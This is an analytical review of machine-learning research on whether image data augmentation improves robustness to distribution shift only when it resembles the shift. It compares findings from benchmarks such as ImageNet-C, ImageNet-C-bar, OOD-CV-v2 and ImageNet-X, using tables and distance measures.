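The paper's summary says that augmentation also significantly improves robustness on real-world data, but this is true only of pretrained networks. When networks were trained from scratch, all four recipes averaged below the baseline. The pretrained gain is also uncertain, because the paper names ResNet-18 as the network for all algorithms, yet the memory use it lists for the augmented networks on iWildCam is the same as ResNet-50's and over three times ResNet-18's. If the augmented networks were ResNet-50s, the average gain falls from nearly seven points to about half a point. This doubt matters less for the controlled datasets, because ResNet-50 did slightly worse than ResNet-18 there when trained from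 scratch.

Pretraining also changed which augmentations helped. ImageNet augmentation raised scores on the controlled datasets by 6.8 points when networks were trained from scratch, but lowered them by one point after pretraining. On Camelyon17, all four recipes scored below the baseline from scratch (72.1% to 77.2%, against 82.8%) and above it after pretraining (88.0% to 90.6%, against 84.4%). The hospitals and the recipes were the same in both cases, so the match between them cannot explain the reversal, and whether an augmentation helps depends partly on what the network has already learned.

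### Which attributes gained

Augmentation can improve average performance across shifts even if the "only if" claim is true, because all the gains could come from attributes that the recipes happen to imitate. The table lists the 15 attributes that Jeon and colleagues shifted, with the closest standard augmentation for each. The right-hand column is a judgement based on the attributes' names, made without looking at the results.

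| Shifted attribute | Dataset | Closest augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour, background colour | dSprites, Shapes3D | Colour jitter |
| Object size | dSprites, Shapes3D | Crops, enlarged to full size |
| Lighting | smallNORB | Changes in brightness |
| Camera direction, camera height | smallNORB | None |
| Hair colour | CelebA | Colour jitter, roughly |
| Smile, straight hair | CelebA | None |
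| Pattern, sleeve, fabric | DeepFashion (clothing) | None |

By this count, seven of the 15 attributes have no match. If we assume for simplicity that each attribute counts equally and that augmentation did nothing for those seven, the other eight would need an average gain of about 14 points to produce the overall 7.4. A gain that large is possible, so the average does not rule out the "only if" claim. The same average could also result from a small gain on every attribute, or from large gains on colour that outweigh losses on camera height.

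Jeon and colleagues do not discuss the gains for each attribute separately. The closest they come is a visualisation of the features that networks learned from CelebA when trained to classify gender. In the training data, black hair was correlated with gender, smiles were rare and straight hair was absent. Cropping with colour jitter was one of the two best methods, although cropping cannot produce a smile. But even the worst method's features appeared insensitive to smiles and straight hair. That method failed on hair colour, the only one of the three attributes that colour jitter can imitate. If anything, this example suggests that matching the shift matters, but it is one visual impression of one combined shift.

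In a supplementary test, the researchers applied impulse noise, snow or an elastic warp to CelebA photographs and treated each corruption as an attribute with two values, present or absent. They had been wary of creating attributes this way because the augmentations under test "might directly address these shifts". RandAugment shears and shifts pictures, which is a little like warping them, but it adds neither noise nor snow. The "only if" claim therefore predicts a gain for warping alone. The charts average the results over the attributes, as the main charts do, so they cannot be used to test this prediction.

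*OOD-CV-v2* tests the attributes separately, using photographs with one unfamiliar property at a time. It covers networks trained to classify objects, detect them and estimate their pose. Besides AugMix, it tests PixMix, which blends photographs with fractals and similar patterns. The table gives the change in percentage points from the same network without the augmentation.

| What is unfamiliar | AugMix, classification | PixMix, classification | PixMix, detection | AugMix, pose estimation |
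|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no shift) | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| Texture | −0.5 | +0.3 | +3.4 | +5.3 |
| Background | +1.7 | +1.8 | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| Weather | +3.0 | +4.1 | +6.4 | +6.1 |
| Object shape | +0.2 | +0.3 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Pose | +0.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 | −0.4 |
| Partial occlusion | +1.2 | +1.3 | +8.5 | +0.5 |

The paper concludes that augmentation improves robustness only to changes in appearance (texture, background and weather) and can reduce robustness to changes in geometry (shape and pose). Its explanation, that these augmentations mostly alter appearance and leave geometry alone, amounts to the strict "only if" claim.

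The figures fit that conclusion fairly well for classification and pose estimation, but not for detection. PixMix raised the detection score by 2.5 points on unfamiliar shapes and 2.0 on unfamiliar poses, while the baseline's scores varied by only about 0.3 between runs. Repainting the photographs in artistic styles also helped detection on both. These results are counterexamples to "only if" as a universal statement, although PixMix also added 1.4 points without any shift, so much of its gain on shape and pose may be general improvement. The evidence supports the claim much better as a statistical tendency, because the gains on weather and background were larger than those on shape and pose in every column.

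The largest gain in the table is for detecting partly hidden objects, and it is hard to say whether PixMix matches that shift. Its patterns obscure parts of objects, but not the way a tree hides part of a car. Someone would have had to decide beforehand whether that counts as a match.

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) placed 3D models of objects in scenes, changed one property at a time and tested networks that other researchers had pretrained. After further training on objects in their usual setting, the networks lost 50 points on average when the pose changed, 22 for the background and 20 for the size, but only 6 for the position and 3 for the colour of the lighting. They suggest that the losses were small for changes that pixel-level augmentation can approximate, which would be expected if augmentation helps only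 when it matches the shift. But they did not compare networks with and without augmentation, and a turned object may simply be harder to recognise than one under coloured light.

Their treatment of size also shows that whether an augmentation matches a shift can depend on details such as the background. A crop enlarges the object and its background together. On the plain backgrounds of dSprites, this looks like a larger object, but in a realistic scene it looks like a closer camera.

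### An early test of the "if" claim

When an augmentation fails in these experiments, someone who thinks that matching the shift is enough to improve generalisation can say that the augmentation was a poor match. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) avoided this problem in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* by using a toy language in which they could make augmentations that matched the shift perfectly.

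Each "sentence" was a sequence of ten numbers, which a small network had to label 1 or 0. The label depended on the right feature, such as whether the sequence began with the same number twice. In the initial 200,000 training examples, half the sequences had both this feature and a misleading one, the presence of the number 2, and were labelled 1. The other half had neither feature and were labelled 0. A network could therefore label all these examples correctly just by looking for a 2. The correlation between the 2 and the label was spurious, because the two features were independent in the test data.

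The researchers then added two kinds of counterexample, using between zero and 100,000 of each. A "2-only" counterexample contains a 2 but not the right feature, so its label is 0. A "feature-only" counterexample has the right feature but no 2, so its label is 1. Both kinds vary the shifted attribute and have correct labels, so unrealistic examples can't explain a failure. The researchers trained 1,191 networks in all.

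Small additions often hurt before larger ones helped. With up to about 2,000 feature-only examples, or 1% of the data, accuracy rose on test sequences of that kind but stayed flat or fell on sequences with neither feature. Jha and colleagues infer that the network still relied only on whether a 2 was present. It had initially output 0 whenever there was no 2, and the new examples taught it to output 1 instead, so the gains and losses on sequences without a 2 cancelled out. With larger additions, accuracy rose on all types of sequence, which suggests that the network had begun to use the right feature.

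The low-dose result shows that the "if" claim does not always hold, because a perfect match brought no overall benefit. A developer who tested only on sequences like the added ones could miss this failure, since they would see a clear improvement.

The kind of counterexample also mattered. Adding 2-only examples made the network better at 2-only sequences but had no significant effect on feature-only ones. For the hardest of the right features, no number of 2-only examples helped with feature-only sequences if the training data held ten or fewer feature-only examples. When feature-only examples made up around 1% of the data, adding 2-only examples could make results worse. This is a practical problem because 2-only examples correspond to the kind that language researchers usually find easy to write. A template can produce any number of sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ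 in meaning, while pairs that share a meaning but few words tend to need a human author.

Random recolouring is less prone to this fault. If most hearts are red and most squares are green, it produces both green hearts and red squares, which are the two kinds of counterexample. The standard recipes also alter most or all of the training images, rather than 1% of them. The warning applies more to a developer who adds a few handmade examples to a large dataset.

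### The difficulty of the right feature

Jha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four right features. They measured each feature's difficulty as the number of bits needed to encode the correct answers using a network trained to detect that feature. The easiest feature, whether the sequence contains a 1, took about 280 bits. A repeated number at the start took 80,000, matching first and last numbers took 120,000, and two equal adjacent numbers anywhere in the sequence took 250,000.

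With the easiest feature, the network learned the right rule even when sequences with both features outnumbered 2-only sequences by 10,000 to one, but with the hardest feature it often failed even when the two kinds of sequence were equally common. It stopped relying on the 2 but did not properly learn to detect equal neighbours unless the training data contained very many feature-only examples. Making a misleading feature useless therefore does not guarantee that a network will learn the right one.

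Experiments on images are consistent with this. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen, who gave networks two equally predictive features and found that they usually favoured the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network. The networks sometimes even preferred an easy feature to a harder one that was more predictive. Recolouring should therefore work better when the network is left to tell hearts from squares than when it is left to tell apart two species that differ only in a few markings.

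The toy task is limited because the network was small and had no pretraining, and because real language contains many misleading features at once. Since the initial training set always had 200,000 examples, the experiment also can't show whether the threshold is a number of examples or a share of the data.

### How much matched variation is enough

Ibrahim and colleagues later tested the same point on realistic images and much larger networks. They rendered their pictures from 3D models, so they could add real variation in pose or size, which heuristic augmentation can only imitate. They varied between 5% and 95% of the pictures of each training object and tested on new objects. The variation helped with every property, but closing most of the gap required varying at least half of the pictures, and even then a large gap remained for pose and size.

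They also tried varying only some of the objects and leaving the others in their usual setting. In that case, too little variation could make the networks worse, much as in the toy language. But varying one property also tended to improve robustness to others. This is evidence against the strict "only if" claim, and it comes from an experiment where the researchers knew exactly what had changed.

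Small amounts of augmented data can help. *CREST* (2023) tested film reviews that a program had rewritten to change their sentiment. Adding rewritten reviews equal to 4% of the original training set improved accuracy on every out-of-distribution dataset. The result may differ from the toy language result because sentiment is fairly easy to learn, or because each rewritten review changes the right feature while leaving much of the misleading material in place.

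An augmentation can match the shift imperfectly and still work better than reweighting the existing data. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) reports a simulation in which each example has a useful part and a misleading part that depends on an attribute. A perfect augmentation changes the misleading part to what it would be under another value of that attribute, and a corrupted one changes it only partly, like recolouring a red heart orange when the aim was yellow. Corruption lowered accuracy when the spurious correlation was strong, but reweighting worked better only when the corruption was severe.

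More data does not make up for varying the wrong thing, however. *ExoGS* (2026) trained robots to handle objects and expanded the training data tenfold in one of three ways: with new camera angles, with new colours, backgrounds and lighting, or with new object positions. When the robots were tested under visual disturbances, new colours, backgrounds and lighting helped most, new camera angles also helped considerably, and new object positions helped only marginally. The original demonstrations already covered many positions, and position was not the main difference between training and use.

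## Measuring how closely an augmentation resembles the shift

So far, it has been a matter of judgement whether inverted colours match a change in object colour, or whether PixMix's patterns match a half-hidden car. Mintun and colleagues instead measure the distance between an augmentation and a corruption. The distance is small if the two change a network's internal features in similar ways, and it can be computed before training a network on the augmentation.

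### From a transformation to a point

An image-recognition network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a class. Mintun and colleagues used the last such list in a network trained on CIFAR-10. If f̂(x) stands for the features of image x, and t(x) for the same image after transformation t, the transformation itself gets the features

f(t) = average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

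The subtraction removes most of what is specific to the picture, such as whether it shows a dog or a truck, and leaves the effect of the transformation. The researchers averaged this effect over the same 100 training images for every transformation. Each blur or rotation becomes one point in a shared space, where two transformations can be close together even if they work differently. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture should give a point near motion blur.

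An augmentation scheme covers many points, since a recipe like AugMix alters each image differently. A corruption also varies a little from image to image. The obvious way to compare the two is to measure the distance between their averages:

d_average = ‖ average of f(a) over augmentations a − average of f(c) over corruptions c ‖

This distance between averages predicts error poorly. For example, suppose the features were a single number and a corruption sat at 10. One augmentation scheme puts all its samples at 6, and another puts half at 10 and half at −10, so its average is 0. The first scheme's average is closer to the corruption (4 away, against 10), but none of its training images affect the network as the corruption does, while half of the second scheme's images do.

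Mintun and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training networks on a mixture of two corruptions, motion blur and impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values), and testing them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between averages grew steadily. But the error hardly rose until the share was almost zero, evidently because the networks needed only a few examples of the noise.

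The researchers therefore measured from the average corruption to the nearest augmentation in a large sample A, and called the result the minimal sample distance:

d_MSD = minimum over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) over corruptions c ‖

In the example with single numbers, this distance is 4 for the narrow scheme and 0 for the broad one. The measure is deliberately asymmetric because a developer who doesn't know which corruption to expect wants a scheme that comes close to many corruptions, and one scheme can't have the same average as each of them.

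A tiny share of matching images was enough, whereas in the toy language of Jha and colleagues, small additions of perfectly matched examples brought no overall benefit. The results probably differ because the toy training data rewarded the network for relying on a misleading feature, which the added examples had to overcome, while ordinary photographs don't reward a network for failing on noisy ones.

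### 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts error using nine simple operations from AugMix. Five were geometric (rotation, and shifts and shears in two directions) and four changed colours or tones. Each subset of the nine was one scheme, giving 2⁹ = 512 in total. For each scheme, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and drew 100,000 sample transformations to find the nearest one.

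They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. ImageNet-C is the equivalent for ImageNet. The corruptions are types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, and they include none of the nine operations.

The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. A correlation of 1 would mean that a more distant scheme always had higher error, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.86 for motion blur, and 0.83 for defocus blur. With features from a network of a different design, most of the correlations were slightly lower, but the pattern was the same.

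Individual operations moved schemes closer to the corruptions those operations resemble. Solarising, which inverts the brightest parts of a picture, brought schemes closer to impulse noise but made little difference to their distance from motion blur. Sideways shifts brought them closer to motion blur but had little effect on their distance from impulse noise. The distances also showed that some names are misleading. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a random square of the image, is close to "glass blur", which shuffles neighbouring pixels and so acts more like noise than like a blur.

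The three exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies too much between images for an average to represent it well. Augmentation may also have had little error to remove on brightened images. *PRIME* (2021), a paper on augmentation with random filters, warps and colour changes, reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 93.6% on brightened images and 95.0% on clean ones. With so little to gain, chance could easily determine the order of the schemes. This doesn't explain the results for JPEG compression and pixelation, on which the same network scored only 77.9% and 75.1%.

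Fog is a different kind of exception. Distance from fog correlated fairly well with error on it across the 512 schemes (0.68), but did not predict AutoAugment's error. So a measure can work well for one family of augmentations and fail for an augmentation outside it.

Differences in room for improvement complicate any comparison of gains across corruptions or datasets. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) tests separately whether training images further from the real distribution help less and whether classifiers that are already accurate gain less. The correlations for the 512 schemes mostly avoid the problem, since each one concerns a single corruption and every scheme started from the same baseline.

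### Resemblance or variety

These correlations do not prove that resemblance to the corruption lowers the error. Adding an operation to a scheme can bring its nearest sample closer to a corruption. Given enough samples, it can't push the nearest sample further away, because the scheme can still produce images without the new operation. Schemes with more operations therefore tend to be closer to every corruption. If variety of operations alone made networks more accurate, distance and error would still be correlated.

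Different operations help with different corruptions, so variety can't be the whole explanation. *PRIME* reports the accuracy of networks trained with one type of change at a time on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 27.3% | 48.6% | 54.8% |
| Colour changes only | 67.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% |
| Warps only | 30.1% | 56.2% | 57.6% |

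Colour changes more than doubled accuracy on noisy images, although the researchers added no noise in training. They explain that blending a recoloured picture with the original produces speckles that resemble noise, while blending in warped copies produces blur. Variety alone would not easily explain why colour changes helped so much more with noise and warps more with blur.

In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues varied the resemblance directly. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by distance from the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained networks with small fixed subsets. Networks trained with only about 100 of the closest transformations did about one percentage point better than those trained with all of AugMix. With the furthest transformations, accuracy fell by about five points. The subsets came from the same recipe and were the same size, so the number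 of transformations can't explain the gap. However, the furthest transformations may also have been the most destructive, which would lower accuracy for a different reason.

This is the best evidence in the study that resemblance itself matters. Always using the closest transformations was only about one point better than using them occasionally among many others. A developer who is unsure what the shift will be therefore loses little by adding dissimilar operations, and may gain a lot if one of them resembles the shift.

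An augmentation that resembles a corruption may help partly by recalibrating the network, which is simpler than teaching it to ignore the corruption. Many networks contain layers that rescale their internal signals using averages and spreads recorded in training. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained without the extra augmentations and updated only those statistics, using augmented images. The distance between augmentation and corruption still predicted error, though less strongly than when they trained the networks fully.

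Even a perfect rank correlation could not settle the strict "only if" claim. It orders the schemes but doesn't show how close an augmentation must be to count as matching the shift. It would also be the same whether all 512 schemes beat the baseline, half did, or none did. It supports a graded version of the claim, in which closer augmentations tend to help more. To test the strict version, researchers would need to fix a cut-off distance in advance and compare every scheme beyond it with the baseline.

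### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

If augmentations do well on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions, their advantage should shrink on other kinds of corruption. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to check this. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, wave patterns, sparkles and several sorts of noise, and generated 100,000 candidate sets of ten. Every set was about as hard for the baseline as ImageNet-C, because otherwise the search for distant corruptions might have found the most severe ones. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed.

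The table gives errors in percent, and the last two columns give the reduction from the baseline in percentage points.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Reduction on C | Reduction on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
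| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Stylized-ImageNet repaints the training photographs in the styles of paintings, and DeepAugment distorts them by passing them through image-processing networks that have been altered internally. Other researchers trained the two networks that use DeepAugment, with different settings, so the reductions for those two are approximate.

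Every augmentation lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions, and the narrowest lost the most. AugMix and Patch Gaussian were almost level on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60% of its gain while Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. Patch Gaussian's error was slightly higher than the baseline's even on two of the new types of noise, brown and plasma, which form smoother patterns than the noise it adds in training.

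Mintun and colleagues also checked whether the new corruptions are harder for any robust network. They tested five networks that owed their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as more training data or a newer architecture. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two did worse by 1.1 points or less. Resemblance to the original benchmark is therefore the more likely explanation for the losses, at least for most of the augmentations. Stylized-ImageNet is harder to explain this way, because its repainted pictures look nothing like any of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, yet it lost two-thirds of its advantage.

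All the augmentations still beat the baseline on average, but this is not a clear counterexample to "only if", because some of the remaining gain probably comes from resemblances between the augmentations and the new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues chose those corruptions for their distance from ImageNet-C, not from the augmentations. AugMix's largest improvement, from 68.6% error to 43.2%, was on blue noise, a type of speckle that is conceptually similar to impulse noise. The researchers describe the large measured distance for blue noise as a possible failure of their method. AutoAugment did well on a checkerboard pattern of blanked-out squares, perhaps because its rotations and shifts also leave blank areas.

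Without those two corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had almost the same error as the baseline (57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4%). AugMix's error was still about three points lower, largely because of its gains on two kinds of wave pattern that don't obviously resemble any of its operations. This is better evidence that an augmentation can help without closely resembling the shift, but it isn't conclusive, because the researchers calculated minimal sample distances only for the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. In that version, distance still predicted error for many of the new corruptions.

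An augmentation aimed at one kind of corruption can also do serious harm under another, which the averages don't show. On the CIFAR-10 version, Patch Gaussian cut the error on blue noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, but raised the error on chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a poor lens produces, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

*PRIME* repeats the comparison with a different measure of closeness. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it takes 100 augmented versions and 75 corrupted ones, and finds the augmented version nearest to each corrupted one in the features of a separately trained network. The average distance was 25.4 for unaltered photographs, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. Accuracy on ImageNet-100-C rose in the same order, from 49.7% to 60.7% to 71.6%. On the dissimilar corruptions it was 55.1%, 61.0% and 65.0%, so about half of each scheme's gain remained.

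*PRIME* compares only two schemes in this way, too few to show how reliably distance predicts error. A thesis covering the same work, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), describes the distance as a measure of "fitness" for the benchmark. That is a good description because a scheme can fit the benchmark closely and still do badly elsewhere. On the checkerboard corruption, for example, PRIME scored 59.2% and ordinary training scored 66.4%.

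### Similarity judged from results

Researchers can also define two corruptions as similar if training on one helps with the other. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) turns this idea into a score. Suppose training on snow makes a network 20 points more robust to snow, while training on frost makes it 10 points more robust to snow. The ratio of the second gain to the first is one half. The score is the average of this ratio and the equivalent ratio for robustness to frost, so it is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 if neither helps with the other.

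A score like this can help predict the results of other networks, though it can't explain the results it comes from. Laugros and colleagues found two corruptions that had no overlap with any of the 15 in ImageNet-C. One replaces the edges of the picture with a plain border, and the other covers a square area with a single shade. They tested four networks that other researchers had made robust to ImageNet-C. The table gives error scores (lower is better), scaled by the difficulty of each corruption.

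| Training | Border | Covered square |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 50 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 56 | 69 |
| Adversarial noise | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four did worse than the standard network on both corruptions. These results fit the "only if" claim better than the averages on ImageNet-C-bar do, and suggest that augmentation can stop helping, or even do harm, when it resembles the shift too little. AugMix's small gain on borders may still fit the claim, because shifting or rotating a picture also leaves blank strips at its edges, but as before, this explanation came after the result.

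Training data can also resemble the test shift without any deliberate augmentation. ImageNet-C tested networks on unfamiliar corruptions when most networks were trained on fairly clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections gathered from the web already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They measured how far ImageNet-C is from LAION, one such collection, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of features. The distance was about 40, compared with about 70 for six new distortions that they designed to be unlike anything on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures.

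For a network trained on web images, the distance from a corruption to the nearest augmentation leaves out much of what the network was trained on. A blur augmentation might closely match a blurred test set and still barely improve accuracy on it, because the network has already been trained on thousands of blurred photographs.

### Distance from the clean images

By definition, a matching augmentation must vary the shifted attribute realistically. Comparing augmented pictures with the clean training data can be a misleading test of this, as *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) shows. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues added computer-generated pictures to the training set and repainted some of them in the styles of paintings, which increased their Fréchet distance from the real pictures.

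On CIFAR-100, the distance was 3.3 when Siedel and colleagues repainted none of the generated images, 9.6 when they repainted 40%, and 13.1 at 50%. Yet accuracy on both clean and corrupted images peaked when they repainted 40% to 50%. They had expected repainting to help by replacing the flawed textures of generated images with arbitrary ones, so that the network would learn from shapes instead.

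This result doesn't contradict the correlations for the 512 schemes, which used the distance between the augmentation and the corruption, because an augmented picture can move away from the clean data and towards the test data at the same time. The result does count against a version of the "if" claim in which "realistic" means close to the original photographs. Because the Fréchet distance depends on averages, it can be large even for a varied scheme that includes some very useful samples.

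### The direction and size of feature changes

Blur and noise are easy to apply to any image, but other shifts replace the images with different ones. In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) compared augmentations with shifts of that kind. They trained part of SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images, on frames from one collection of videos. They then tested the model on 23 other datasets, including street scenes, microscope images and X-rays of luggage.

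They recorded 32 features in the part of the model that draws the outlines. For each feature, they calculated the average change an augmentation caused on the training images, and the average difference between the training images and those of the other datasets. The correlation between these two lists of 32 numbers indicates whether the augmentation pushes the features in the same direction as the real shift. The length of the augmentation's list, treated as a vector, indicates how far it pushes them. The last column of the table is a score out of 100 for the quality of the outlines, averaged over the 23 datasets.

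| Training | Correlation with real shift | Size of change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | | | 79.87 |
| Random noise | −0.005 | 0.0162 | 80.81 |
| DSU | 0.815 | 0.0037 | 80.35 |
| MixStyle | 0.824 | 0.0044 | 80.37 |
| Targeted image generation | 0.579 | 0.0919 | 78.19 |
| RUAC | 0.811 | 0.0460 | 81.62 |

MixStyle blends the feature statistics of different images, and DSU adds random variation to those statistics. RUAC, the researchers' own method, trains a second network to find colour changes and small warps that make the task difficult. It also warps the correct outlines to match the warped images.

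MixStyle, DSU and RUAC all push the features in nearly the same direction as the real shift, but RUAC's changes are more than ten times as large as the other two's. RUAC gained 1.75 points over the baseline, while MixStyle and DSU each gained about half a point. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an augmentation needs both the right direction and sufficient size, and these results show at least that direction alone is not enough for a large gain.

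If a match means a similar direction of change, random noise is a counterexample to the strict "only if" claim. Its changes were uncorrelated with the real shift, yet it improved the score by almost one point, more than MixStyle or DSU did. The comparison between noise and MixStyle may not be reliable, though. In a set of shorter training runs, the reported scores for RUAC with identical settings were 77.47 and 77.84, a difference of 0.37, which is nearly as large as the 0.44 gap between noise and MixStyle.

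Targeted image generation did worst, even though its changes were the largest and the researchers aimed it at the test data. They wrote nine text prompts describing the kinds of images on which results were below average, and had an image generator redraw the training pictures to match. According to Zhou and colleagues, the redrawn objects no longer lined up with their correct outlines. If so, the method broke the requirement to preserve the label, and its failure doesn't count against the "if" claim. Neither the correlation nor the size of the change reveals this fault, because both are calculated without the labels.

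The measurements may also be unreliable, because both columns of feature changes depend on averages, which let opposite changes cancel out. If MixStyle makes some images warmer and others cooler, the average change could be tiny even when the individual changes are large. This may partly explain the small changes recorded for MixStyle and DSU. The correlations may also depend on just a few features, because one of the 32 was among the three most shifted in 18 of the 23 datasets.

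With only five methods, many other explanations would fit the scores equally well. RUAC also searches for difficult examples and alters the shapes of objects, so it differs from MixStyle in more than the size of its changes. Zhou and colleagues did the analysis to explain why their method had done best, so their explanation is still an untested hypothesis. A direct test would be to strengthen MixStyle until its changes were as large as RUAC's and see whether its score rose to match.

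Measuring similarity in advance also requires examples from the shifted distribution. The examples don't need labels, so this is easier than measuring accuracy, but a developer often has no images from the next hospital or camera. The minimal sample distance requires more, because it compares the same picture with and without the corruption. Anyone can make such a pair by blurring a photograph, but new photographs taken by other people in other places have no unshifted originals.

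## Comparisons of trained models on natural photographs

Researchers who study natural shifts usually compare models instead of measuring similarity. They run many trained classifiers on the same sets of unaltered photographs and look for what the more accurate ones have in common. Some sets differ from the training data because someone collected them separately. In others, people have labelled what is unusual about each picture. These tests are realistic, but researchers often don't know which attribute has shifted, and the models differ in much more than their augmentation.

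### Separating augmentation from other differences

A network trained with AugMix may recognise more of the new photographs than one trained without it only because it also has a newer architecture or more training data. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, removed both differences by comparing 48 classifiers that all had the ResNet-50 architecture and used no data from outside ImageNet. Earlier studies had linked robustness to biases such as relying on an object's shape instead of its texture, but many of those correlations disappeared in this comparison. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that some researchers had prepared their test images inconsistently, so comparing scores copied from different papers is risky.

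The best crop strength also depends on the length of training. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, trained 522 small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with random crops of different strengths. After 30 passes through ImageNet, networks whose crops covered at least 25% of the picture reached 69.7% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, against 67.1% for those whose crops could shrink to 2.5%. After 300 passes, the networks with the smaller minimum crop did better, at 79.8% against 78.9%. A comparison on shifted pictures could mislead in the same way if it used only one length of training.

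The hardest difference to remove is overall accuracy, because a better classifier usually does better on everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data but lost 14 points instead of five. They therefore fit a line to models trained without any special attempt at robustness, and use it to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its in-distribution accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the prediction:

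effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from in-distribution accuracy

If models that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 64% on a new test set, a model with the same ImageNet score that gets 67% on the new set has an effective robustness of three points.

A method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, which would not be useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data compared with the same model without the method. The "if" and "only if" claims, as worded, are about relative robustness, whereas effective robustness is closer to the extra loss caused by the shift.

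Correcting for accuracy can change a conclusion. An earlier study of video frames found correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness to the small differences between neighbouring frames. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5, and attribute the difference partly to overall accuracy and partly to their more carefully checked frames.

### Side effects in ImageNet-X

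For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) asked annotators what was unusual about each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. Annotators saw each photograph beside three typical pictures of the same class and chose which of 16 factors set it apart, such as pose, background, colour, darkness or partial view. The researchers then used the annotator's written description to choose one main factor per photograph.

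They measured a model's weakness on a factor with an error ratio:

error ratio = error rate on photographs with that factor ÷ error rate on all photographs

A ratio of 2 for texture means that the model fails twice as often on objects with an unusual texture as overall. Across 2,200 models, strengths and weaknesses were much the same whatever the architecture or training method. In a closer comparison of 209 models, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well, and methods such as AutoAugment and CutMix did not significantly improve performance on individual factors.

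A comparison this broad could easily hide the effect of one augmentation, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed and the strength of one augmentation. Stronger colour jitter lowered the error ratios for unusual colours and dark pictures, as one would expect if augmentation helps when it matches the shift. But it also lowered the ratio for objects that fill the frame, although colour jitter changes neither size nor position. It raised the ratio for pose, a factor that also covers the object's position in the picture.

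The paper plots these effects but doesn't give the numbers. Judging by the scales of the charts, the ratio ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.82 for pose, 1.10 to 1.15 for colour, and 1.2 to 1.6 for dark pictures. For a model that misclassifies 25% of all photographs, the change for pose would raise the error rate on those pictures from 19.5% to 20.5%, while the change for darkness would cut the error rate on dark pictures from 40% to 30%.

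The smaller effect can still matter more if it applies to more photographs. Pose is the main factor in 15,031 of the photographs and darkness in only 123, so in this example the network would classify about 150 fewer photographs with unusual poses correctly, and about 12 more dark ones.

Other augmentations also had side effects. Stronger crops helped with pose and partial views, which cropping imitates, but also with unusual patterns. They made networks relatively worse at unusual subcategories, such as a rare breed of dog. Blurring helped with texture and subcategory but hurt performance on pose.

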